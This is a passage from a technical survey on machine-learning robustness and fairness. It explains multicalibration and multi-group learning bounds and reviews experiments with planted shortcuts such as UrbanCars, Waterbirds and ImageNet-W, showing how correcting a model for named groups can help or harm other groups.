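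The loop must stop because each correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. If a group makes up a share γ of the population and its average prediction is off by δ, then shifting its predictions by δ lowers the mean squared distance by γδ². In the example, each correction removes 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 from a starting total of 0.04, so nothing is left after four. In general, a predictor that starts at 50% for everybody has a squared distance of at most 1/4. If every group has at least a share γ and the loop corrects only gaps above α, it can make at most

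1 / (4γα²)

corrections when it measures the gaps exactly. With γ and α both at 0.05, that is 2,000, however many groups the family contains. Sampling error in the measured gaps changes the constant. For multicalibration the limit is higher, of the order of 1/(γα⁴), because the loop corrects smaller cells made up of a group and a predicted value.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a practical version of the algorithm that saves each correction in a list so that it can apply them in order to new data. A new patient's prediction therefore receives the corrections for every listed group the patient belongs to, even if no one has examined that patient's combination of attributes.

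Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that any predictor can be post-processed into a multicalibrated one whose overall mean squared error is at most slightly higher. If the predictions change a lot, they become more accurate. But these results apply to probabilities, not to the correct classifications that the transfer effect concerns. A group's average prediction can move from 30% to its true rate of 45% without changing any yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 50%.

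### The cost of a larger family

The number of examples that the original algorithm needs grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

The required data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a rule can cover very many of them. Doubling the hospital's attributes from 100 to 200 increases the number of four-attribute groups from 63 million to about a billion, but raises the natural logarithm only from 18 to 21. Greater accuracy and smaller groups increase the required data more. Halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the minimum share γ multiplies it by about 2.8.

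*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) summarises tighter results. They use an overall error measure ε that gives small groups less weight. Finite families need about 1/ε³ examples, so halving ε takes eight times as much data. For infinite families, the standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points the family can split in every possible way. About 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples are enough for a learner with unlimited computation.

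Computation is the harder problem, because a simple audit has to check every group. A learning algorithm can sometimes find a badly predicted group without checking them all, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is as hard in general as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that correlates with the labels whenever the family contains one. Researchers believe this is intractable for many rich families. Okoroafor gives an efficient algorithm for families on which an ordinary training routine can find the best-fitting rule. It needs about d/ε³ examples, and no efficient method that accesses the family only through such a routine can use far fewer once d exceeds roughly 1/ε. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, measuring the multicalibration error of a given model is harder for some families than training a multicalibrated one.

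### A limit on harm to every group in the family

*Multi-group learning* gives a guarantee about error itself. Rothblum and Yona formalised it in 2021. The developer chooses a family of groups G and a set of reference models H, and looks for a predictor f such that, for every group g in G,

error of f on g ≤ lowest error on g of any model in H + ε

Each group thus gets a model almost as good as the best one in H for that group. Tosh and Hsu (2022), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give two algorithms for this. The simpler one starts with the best model overall and looks for a group on which another model in H is clearly better. It then adds a rule to the front of a list, "if the case belongs to this group, use that model", and repeats until no model in H would be a large enough improvement for any group.

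Their more complicated algorithm replaces ε with a margin that depends on the group. Up to a constant factor, it is

√( log(|H| · |G|) / number of training examples in g )

Suppose H contains a million models. The margins below, which ignore the constant factor, are for a developer who names a single group and for one who allows all 63 million combinations of four attributes.

| Training examples in the group | One named group | 63 million groups |
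|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 points | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

Protecting every group in the family takes about 2.3 times as many examples per group as protecting one. Rothblum and Yona's earlier result required far more data. Tosh and Hsu calculate that the amount was proportional to 1/(ε⁸δ⁴γ), ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ is the share of the smallest group. Halving ε therefore multiplied the data required by about 256 instead of four.

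This guarantee limits how negative the transfer effect can be if standard training also chooses its model from H, because that model's error on any group is at least the lowest error in H. The new predictor's error therefore exceeds the standard model's by at most the margin on every group in G, including groups that nobody has examined. The transfer effect is positive on any group in G where some model in H beats the standard model by more than the margin.

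The result is consistent with the lemma in the previous section, by which any change from an exact optimum must make some group worse. That lemma covers only changes to other models in H. Here f may lie outside H because it can combine one model for older patients with another for younger ones, so improving predictions for one group need not worsen them for the other.

To apply the right model, however, f must be able to recognise the group from the input. It can do this for "images with water in the background", but "landbirds on water" depends on the label, so a rule could identify that group only by first solving the task. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the images with water show waterbirds. A model that misclassifies 30% of the landbirds on water, but none of the waterbirds there, has an error of only about 4% on water images as a whole. A family of simple background rules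 would therefore miss most of the failure that Group DRO was meant to correct.

### Guarantees for unseen populations

Multiaccuracy on one population can also imply good estimates for others. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, consider a hospital that has outcomes for its own patients and wants to estimate average outcomes elsewhere. The usual method, *propensity score reweighting*, estimates how much more or less common each kind of patient is in the new population and reweights the hospital's data to match. The estimation must be repeated for each new population. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the source population (here, the hospital's own patients) and average its predictions over any target population.

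Let w(x) be the ratio of how common input x is in the target to how common it is in the source. If people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, then

average outcome in target − average prediction in target = source average of w(x) · (y − f(x))

The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy condition in which w(x) replaces the group. If the family contains w and the predictor satisfies the condition with tolerance α, the estimate for the target is off by at most α, even though the target was unknown during training. If the family only approximates w, the bound also includes the approximation error. Kim and colleagues call a predictor *universally adaptable* if it does nearly as well as propensity score reweighting on any target.

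They tested this with two American health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 adults, 27.7% of whom died within 15 years, while the rate in the target survey was 17.6%. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, overestimated mortality in the target by 1.11 percentage points. Auditing and correcting it on source data alone reduced the error to 0.52 points, compared with 2.37 for ordinary propensity reweighting. The size of the error also fell in 11 of the 12 demographic groups reported, for example from 2.91 to 1.55 points for Hispanic people. For people aged 75 and over, it rose from 0.51 to 2.19 points.

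A second test shows how much the choice of family matters. Kim and colleagues used survey data on voting and artificially exaggerated the difference between source and target. When they did this with a logistic formula, a predictor audited with ridge regression (a form of linear regression) had low error, but one audited with decision trees had considerable error. When they used a decision tree instead of the formula, the tree-audited predictor did well.

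The two conditions rule out many of the cases in this subject. The assumption that people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome fails for the former smokers in the rehabilitation centre. The method also can't handle a population that includes kinds of patients who never appear in the source data, because no finite weight can represent them. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over a population, so predictions that are too high for some people can offset predictions that are too low for others.

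### Multicalibration compared with standard training

Ordinary training may already provide much of this protection. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of tables, text and images. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", and measured the worst calibration error in any group. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

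They also tested isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that fits one rising curve to everyone's scores and uses no group labels. Some of their worst-group calibration errors appear below. MEPS contains health survey data, and Amazon Polarity contains product reviews.

| Data and model | Standard training | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
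| MEPS, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| CivilComments, language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Amazon Polarity, neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups too, and multicalibration added little. One dataset of mortgage applications was an exception, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07. Models that started out poorly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, improved a lot, though isotonic regression often improved them almost as much. The strongest evidence for multicalibration came from text and images, where the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. On one set of tissue images, that error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

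Holding back training data for the algorithms' corrections can lower accuracy, by about two points in one mortgage experiment, and the results depend heavily on tuning. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration beats setting data aside for multicalibration on some benchmarks. It attributes part of the difficulty to rounding predictions to a fixed set of values at every step.

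Isotonic regression improved the worst group in four of the six text and image experiments, although it has no access to groups. This is a positive spillover to groups outside its objective, but in calibration instead of accuracy. The multicalibration results are weaker evidence of transfer, because Hansen and colleagues corrected and tested the models on the same groups, each with more than 0.5% of the data. The experiment closest to the theory would correct a model for a very rich family of groups and then test it on simpler groups that people care about, but they left this for future work.

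### Groups outside the family

A group that only resembles a member of the family gets weaker protection. Suppose that the family contains S, that a predictor satisfies multiaccuracy on S with tolerance α, and that h is an unanticipated group outside the family. Each person who belongs to one of the two groups but not the other can change the total error by at most 1. The average prediction for h is therefore off by at most

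( α · share of S + share of people in exactly one of the two groups ) / share of h

If S and h each make up 5% of the population and share 90% of their members, this limit is α plus 20 percentage points. If they share only half, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Corrections can also harm such a group. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone on a hospital ward where the true average is 50%, and a fifth of the patients have a trait that the records don't mention.

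| Patients on the ward | True risk | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait (80%) | 55% | 30% | 50% |
| With the trait (20%) | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Whole ward | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The correction makes the average prediction for the ward exactly right and lowers the predictions' mean squared distance from the true risks from 0.05 to 0.01. But the predictions for patients with the trait, which were correct before, are now 20 percentage points too high. If the trait is unrelated to anything in the records, no audit based on those records can find this error, however rich its family of rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may provide no meaningful guarantee for the people who need protection when the recorded attributes are too few to identify them.

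## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can measure how training on named groups affects other groups by building a dataset with two or more shortcuts and giving the training method labels for only some of them. The remaining shortcuts define the withheld groups. Because the researchers compose the images, they can include enough test examples of every group to measure the effect directly.

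### Two shortcuts, one label

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset for this purpose in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to label the car "urban" (a sedan or hatchback, for example) or "country" (a truck or van). The two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the object, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training images, each shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The training images therefore divide into the following shares, where "usual" means usual for that type of car.

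| Background | Object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% |

The test set has equal numbers of each combination. Li and colleagues compute the *in-distribution accuracy*, the average accuracy over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. They then report how far accuracy falls below this average when only the background is unusual (the background gap), when only the object is (the object gap), and when both are (the combined gap). Standard training appears three times below because Li and colleagues used different labels to decide when to stop training.

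| Method | Shortcuts with labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Background | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Standard training | Object | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Standard training | Both | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
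| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points when it had only background labels, but the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9. When it had only object labels, the object gap almost vanished and the background gap doubled. All three gaps shrank when Group DRO had both sets of labels, but in-distribution accuracy fell by six points.

A gap can change because accuracy on the group changes or because in-distribution accuracy does. Subtracting the gap from in-distribution accuracy gives accuracy on the group, and comparing that with the group's accuracy under standard training gives the transfer effect. These are the changes, in percentage points, for three methods that had labels for one shortcut.

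| Method | Shortcut with labels | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | +8.6 | −17.4 | +10.2 |
| Resampling (discarding images) | Background | +10.7 | −30.3 | +27.5 |
| DFR | Background | +4.4 | −2.7 | +9.2 |
| Group DRO | Object | −17.9 | +8.6 | +12.0 |
| Resampling (discarding images) | Object | −49.3 | +9.0 | +1.9 |
| DFR | Object | −3.9 | +2.2 | +3.7 |

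In every row, accuracy fell on the images where only the unlabelled shortcut was unusual. DFR caused the smallest drop, but it also produced the smallest gain for the labelled shortcut.

The damage from Group DRO would not show up in a worst-group score. Under standard training, accuracy is lowest on images where both shortcuts are unusual, at 29.3%. Group DRO with background labels raised it to 39.5%, still the lowest of the four combinations, so the worst-group score improved by ten points. But accuracy on cars with only an unusual object fell from 86.5% to 69.1%, and these images are 19 times as common in the training set as those where both shortcuts are unusual. Li and colleagues introduced the separate gaps because worst-group accuracy measures performance only on the rarest combination.

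The gaps can also be misleading, because they can shrink even when accuracy falls. With labels for both shortcuts, Group DRO narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 10.9 points, but accuracy on cars with only an unusual background fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. The gap shrank because in-distribution accuracy fell by more.

A developer with only the background labels would see little sign of harm. In data with the same correlations as the training set, 95% of the cars on an unusual background appear with their usual object. The accuracies above imply that, on such data, Group DRO would raise accuracy on the worst named group from about 80% to 89% and lower it on the other named group from 99% to 96%.

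This also helps to explain why the model comes to rely on the object. A model that used only the object, not the car, would be correct about 95% of the time in every named group, because the object agrees with the label equally often on either background. Group DRO penalises reliance on the background, but relying on the object is an easy way to lower the loss of the worst named group.

### Methods that train without shortcut labels

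Li and colleagues found the same problem in several methods that infer the groups. JTT's result, for example, depends on which shortcut its briefly trained first model learned. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), a standard model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were slightly above 70%.

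| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

One more epoch reversed which shortcut JTT corrected and which it made worse.

Some methods avoided this trade-off. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, raised accuracy by 3.4 points on cars with only an unusual background, 2.6 points on those with only an unusual object and 8.1 points on those with both. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, did not change accuracy on cars with only an unusual background, but raised it by 7 points on those with only an unusual object and 33 points on those with both. Neither method targets a particular shortcut. However, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on labelled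 validation images to decide when to stop training, so the groups were not completely withheld.

### Why some groups get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simple linear model in which each cue casts a weighted vote. The weight of a cue that agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training data is

s = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A cue that is right 95% of the time has a weight of about 2.9, and one that is right 88% of the time has a weight of about 2. The cues are independent once the label is fixed. To *cover* a shortcut means to edit the training images so that it varies at random, for example by giving every car a random background. A covered shortcut has no vote. The score for a group is

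score = s of the core feature + s of each uncovered shortcut that points to the right label − s of each uncovered shortcut that points to the wrong one

and the model classifies the group correctly if the score is above zero. Suppose that the shape of the car has a weight of 2, and the background and the object have a weight of 3 each.

| Background | Object | Score before | Score after covering the background |
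|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Unusual | Usual | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Usual | Unusual | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The third row is a sedan next to a cow on a city street. At first, the street offsets the cow and the model gets the answer right. Once the background no longer affects the prediction, the cow outweighs the shape of the car and the model gets the answer wrong. Alavi calls this a loss of "accidental support". The score rises in the second and fourth rows and falls in the third, as accuracy did when Group DRO was given background labels in UrbanCars.

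The lowest score in the table rises from −4 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, covering another shortcut can never reduce worst-group accuracy, even when it causes a group that was classified correctly to be misclassified. The harm also depends on the core feature's strength. If the car's shape had a weight of 4, the third row would drop from 4 to 1 and stay correct. The model classifies every group correctly if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so a developer does not always have to find every shortcut.

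Alavi tested these predictions on a network trained to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. With standard training, the network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%. When Alavi covered a shortcut that pointed to the right label but left another that pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 32.7 percentage points on average.

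A larger version had eight shortcuts, of which Alavi covered four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. Of these 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. Correcting four shortcuts therefore gave the network no general resistance to shortcuts.

The harm was much smaller on real photographs. Alavi gave Waterbirds a second shortcut, a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time, and started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

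| Shortcuts covered | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | Not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | Not given | 85.8% |
| Both | Not given | Not given | 98.2% |

Covering one shortcut lowered the score of the group that depended on it by four to six points, while the worst group gained 19 to 27. The pretrained network recognises birds well, which corresponds to a large weight on the core feature in Alavi's model. In the cat and dog experiment, the network was trained from scratch, and the core feature alone was enough for only about 73% accuracy.

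### Watermarks in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because the images come from the websites of carton factories. The validation images of cartons have no watermark. To test whether models rely on the watermark, they added a similar one to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

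They then trained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to remove one shortcut at a time. Texture augmentation repaints an image in another style, and background augmentation changes what is behind the object. The *carton gap* below is the rise in accuracy on cartons when the watermark is added, so a larger gap means the model relies more on the watermark.

| Training images | Carton gap | Loss of accuracy over all classes with the watermark |
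|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30 points | 25.4 points |
| Altered texture | 36 points | 25.9 points |
| Altered background | 36 points | 25.0 points |
| Added watermarks | 14 points | 5.8 points |

Both texture and background augmentation increased the carton gap. Li and colleagues suggest that the augmentations leave the watermark intact or make it more noticeable. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. Over all 1,000 classes, the loss caused by the watermark grew by half a point with texture augmentation and shrank slightly with background augmentation. The two augmentations clearly did not remove the reliance on watermarks, but the evidence that they made it worse is weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars.

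Li and colleagues propose a remedy called *Last Layer Ensemble*, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration on top of shared features. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and gives the corresponding layer more weight. On UrbanCars this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet it reduced the carton gap to 10 points and lowered reliance on texture and background.

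Last Layer Ensemble needs no shortcut labels on individual images, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut exist to design the alterations. It corrects several known shortcuts without making the model rely more on one as it relies less on another. It has no alteration or layer for a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### An unknown shortcut of varying strength

The harm from an unlabelled shortcut should depend on how well it predicts the label. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, varied how well it does so in a dataset called Dominoes-CMF. The model must recognise whether the top half of each image shows a vehicle or an animal. The bottom half shows a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, coloured red or green. Digits go with vehicles and clothes with animals 75% of the time, and the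 methods may use labels for this shortcut. Colour is the unlabelled shortcut, and it agrees with the label in 85%, 90% or 95% of the images.

They compared DFR with their own method, EVaLS, which also refits only the last layer. EVaLS refits it on equal numbers of the held-out images with the highest and lowest losses in each class, since the high-loss images include many that lack a shortcut. It also infers groups for tuning, so it needs no group labels. A variant, EVaLS-GL, uses labels for the known shortcut in tuning. Each score is the lowest accuracy among all eight combinations of class, style and colour.

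| Method | Use of labels for the known shortcut | Colour 85% | Colour 90% | Colour 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 68.3% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| DFR | Fitting and tuning | 70.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS-GL | Tuning | 70.1% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS | None | 73.0% | 67.1% | 51.2% |

DFR improved the worst group's score at every strength, although it had no information about colour. But when colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, labels for the known shortcut alone closed only about a seventh of the gap between standard training and DFR with labels for both shortcuts, which scored about 77%.

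The worst-group score is again an incomplete test. Under standard training with the strongest colour shortcut, accuracy was 36.8% on vehicles where both shortcut features were unusual and 63.1% on vehicles where only the colour was unusual. The second group corresponds to the one that Group DRO harmed in UrbanCars, and it could have lost 20 points under DFR without becoming the worst group.

EVaLS did better than DFR with less information, probably because a high loss can identify images that lack either shortcut, whereas labels for digits and clothes cover only one of the shortcuts. Its lead was clear when the colour shortcut was strong, but at 85% it was smaller than the variation between runs. Every correction also lowered average accuracy substantially. With the strongest colour shortcut, average accuracy was 95.4% under standard training, 81.5% with DFR and 77.5% with EVaLS.

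Results on UrbanCars suggest that the data used for the correction can matter as much as the labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% for DFR with labels for one shortcut. Li and colleagues found that DFR reached only 44.5% on images where both shortcuts were unusual, even with labels for both. Alavi rebuilt the dataset and obtained 86.9% for DFR with both sets of labels after fitting the last layer on validation images. The UrbanCars validation set is balanced, so neither shortcut predicts the class. Using a shortcut therefore does little to help a last layer fitted on this data classify the images, whether or not anyone has labelled that shortcut. Few developers could be sure that their validation set is free of shortcuts they don't know about.

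### A simulation with opposite cues

The training sets of UrbanCars and Dominoes-CMF include images that lack the unknown shortcut, spread across the named groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* instead simulates a whole group that the developer leaves out, to illustrate its theorem about omitted groups.

Each simulated example has two shortcuts, A and B, and five features that determine the label, apart from some noise. In the known groups, B agrees with the label and A points the opposite way. In the omitted group, this is reversed. Each known group has 1,000 examples, and the omitted group has 100, 200 or 300. Standard training uses all the examples, while group DRO gives those in the omitted group a weight of zero.

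| Number of known groups | Accuracy lost on the omitted group under Group DRO |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 to 40 points |
| 2 | 16 to 40 points |
| 3 | 14 to 22 points |
| 4 | 6 to 22 points |

In the worst case, accuracy on the omitted group fell from 85.1% to 44.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The ranges cover the three sizes of the omitted group, and each result is an average of three runs that sometimes differed widely.

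This outcome follows from the design, because the best way to classify the known groups is to follow B and reverse A, and both rules are wrong for the omitted group. Standard training learns a compromise because its data also include that group's examples. With one known group, Group DRO has only one loss to minimise, so it amounts to ordinary training on that group alone. The drop of 22 to 40 points in that row therefore measures the effect of removing the omitted group's data, not of balancing groups.

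Cues can conflict in reality, as they do for the former smokers described by Srivastava and colleagues. The simulation shows that Group DRO can do serious harm when cues conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur in practice.

### From a few planted cues to many natural ones

Planted shortcuts are good for identifying causes. In UrbanCars, the correlations, the images and the network are the same whether or not Group DRO has the background labels, so when the object gap more than doubles, giving it those labels is the only plausible reason. Field data rarely allow such a clean comparison because nobody knows all the shortcuts in them.

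The weakness of these experiments is that the experimenters choose the cues. There are usually two to eight cues, most agree with the class label 95% of the time, and each is easy for a network to detect. They are also independent of one another given the class label, so annotating one provides no extra information about another. By contrast, in the CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, where transfer was positive, the named attributes included a close proxy for the hidden one. Whether transfer is positive or negative can therefore depend on how the known and unknown shortcuts are related, which the designer of a planted dataset decides.

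Most of these experiments also use image classifiers that are small by the standards of 2026. Li and colleagues did test CLIP, an early vision-language model that learns from captioned pictures, and found a carton gap of 12 to 16 points. Alavi repeated the Waterbirds experiment with a version of CLIP, and the average changes again went in the predicted directions. Neither result is strong evidence about current models. A more recent audit, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), relates the design of 194 vision-language models to their worst-group performance. It does not measure transfer, because it compares how developers pretrained the models and does not correct any of them for a named shortcut.

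The closest test on vision-language models gave a more encouraging result. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with roughly 11,000 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. To check each cue, they generated images with and without it, and kept the cues that lowered at least one leading model's accuracy by 30 points or more. This left 124 shortcuts, each with one original question and ten artificial images.

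They then trained two models on 70% of the shortcuts, used another 10% for validation, and tested the models on the remaining 20%. Training on the original questions alone raised accuracy on these unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 45.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 41.6% to 59.2% for Llama-3.2-11B. Training Qwen on the artificial images raised its accuracy to 78.4%.

This is positive transfer to withheld shortcuts, the opposite of the result in UrbanCars. The most obvious difference is the variety of shortcuts. A model can satisfy the Group DRO objective on UrbanCars by replacing one shortcut with another, but no single replacement works for dozens of unrelated shortcuts. Alavi's experiment suggests that eight shortcuts are too few for this transfer, though it used a small network trained from scratch.

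A fifth of 124 shortcuts is only about 25 original questions, so a ten-point rise amounts to two or three more correct answers per run. Every shortcut in the training set also comes from the same process, which selects scenes where the most obvious answer is wrong. A model might therefore learn to avoid obvious answers without getting any better at interpreting the scene. The 14% fall in Qwen's overall performance fits this explanation, although Yang, Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy.

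## Experiments that change which groups are used in training

In UrbanCars, a second shortcut, unrelated to the first, defined the withheld groups. A neglected group may instead suffer from the same shortcut as other groups, but more severely. Alloula, Jones, Glocker and Papież (2025) studied this case in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* by keeping the training data fixed and changing the grouping that each method received. They trained 306 models on four datasets, using four methods and up to 15 groupings.

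### A visible gap with a hidden cause

Each dataset has a label and two yes-or-no attributes, A and S. A is the shortcut. S does not predict the label, but A agrees with the label more often in one S group (95% of training examples) than in the other (80%). The design was inspired by X-ray models that relied on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut (A) | Exposure (S) | Size |
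|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Gender | Religion | 8,900 |

In the test set, all eight combinations of label, A and S are equally common, so the shortcut is right only half the time. A model that can recognise S may rely on the shortcut more for the more exposed group and make more mistakes on that group. On the X-rays, a developer would see a gap between men and women, although the cause is the pacemaker.

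The four methods were Group DRO, resampling, training a separate classifier for each group, and pushing the network to represent all groups alike. The measure of overall performance was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Grouping by S lowered overall AUC in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset, even though S was the attribute with the visible gap.

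Grouping by S did not help the S groups either.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worst S group |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% |
| S | 69.4% |
| A and label | 77.9% |

Grouping by A and label therefore had a transfer effect of +7.4 points on the worst S group, which was not one of the named groups. Tuning on the S groups is unlikely to explain this gain, because the researchers tuned only the standard model, by its validation AUC, and used preset values for the other methods' extra settings. The S groups gained because they shared a cause with the named groups. Once the model relied less on the shortcut, the shortcut did less harm to the group more exposed to it. The two shortcuts in UrbanCars had no such link, and correcting one made the model rely more on the other.

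How much reducing bias on a named attribute affects bias on an unnamed one also depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) tested methods on tabular data by reducing bias by sex and measuring the effect on bias by race, and the reverse. Five methods worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%, while two others, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, had much larger side effects. These figures measure gaps between groups, not accuracy.

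### Why balancing S changes nothing

Arithmetic on the training data explains most of the result. The table shows each cell's share of the data, and each row represents two cells, one for each label.

| Exposure | Shortcut and label | Training data | After balancing S | After balancing A and label | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Agree | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| High | Disagree | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
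| Low | Agree | 20% | 20% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Low | Disagree | 5% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Each S group already makes up half of the data, so balancing them changes nothing. Grouping by A and label separates the examples where the shortcut fails from the rest, in groups that each make up 6.25% of the data. Balancing raises each of these groups to 25%.

The researchers measured the distance between the training and test data by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Their printed values match the version

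KL = Σ (test share) · ln(test share / training share)

They write the formula with the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 for the original data instead of the 0.527 they report. All eight test shares are equal, so the divergence is the average logarithm over the four rows:

- before balancing: (−0.64 + 2.30 − 0.47 + 0.92) / 4 = 0.527
- after balancing A and label: (−0.08 + 0.92 + 0.09 − 0.47) / 4 = 0.113

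The largest term before balancing, 2.30, comes from the rarest cells, whose share of the training data is a tenth of their share of the test data. The lowest divergence that each grouping can reach by reweighting is as follows.

| Grouping | Lowest divergence |
|---|---|
| Label alone, S alone, A alone, or S and label | 0.527 |
| A and label | 0.113 |
| Whether the shortcut agrees with the label | 0.113 |
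| A, S and label | 0 |

Reweighting by the right attribute, A, helps only if the groups are also split by label. The two values of A are equally common, so balancing A alone has no effect. Methods that build a model around each group can benefit from A alone. Training separate classifiers for the A groups improved performance on three of the four datasets.

Groupings with lower divergence tended to have higher AUC. In a repeat of the digits experiment with a weaker shortcut, the correlation between divergence and AUC was −0.97 for Group DRO and −0.99 for resampling.

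The cell shares show that the transfer to the S groups is incomplete. After A and the label are balanced, the shortcut agrees with the label in exactly half of all examples, but still in 73% of the high-exposure examples and only 36% of the low-exposure ones. A model that recognises S could exploit both patterns, and only a grouping that includes S removes them.

However, the divergence is a crude measure. If Group DRO gave the low-exposure group three quarters of the weight, the shortcut would agree with the label in 84% of the weighted data instead of 87.5%. That should help, but the divergence would rise to 0.67 because the two S groups would no longer be balanced.

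The calculation also requires the test distribution, and a developer who could fill in all eight cells would already know the shortcut. It therefore explains why a grouping worked but cannot select one for an undiagnosed problem. The researchers also constructed all four datasets to have the same kind of bias in the same proportions. A model can also do badly on a group because the group has few examples or harder cases, and correcting a shortcut may not help with either. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing can fail to make a model fair or robust, and recommends using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to choose a remedy.

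### Finer groups

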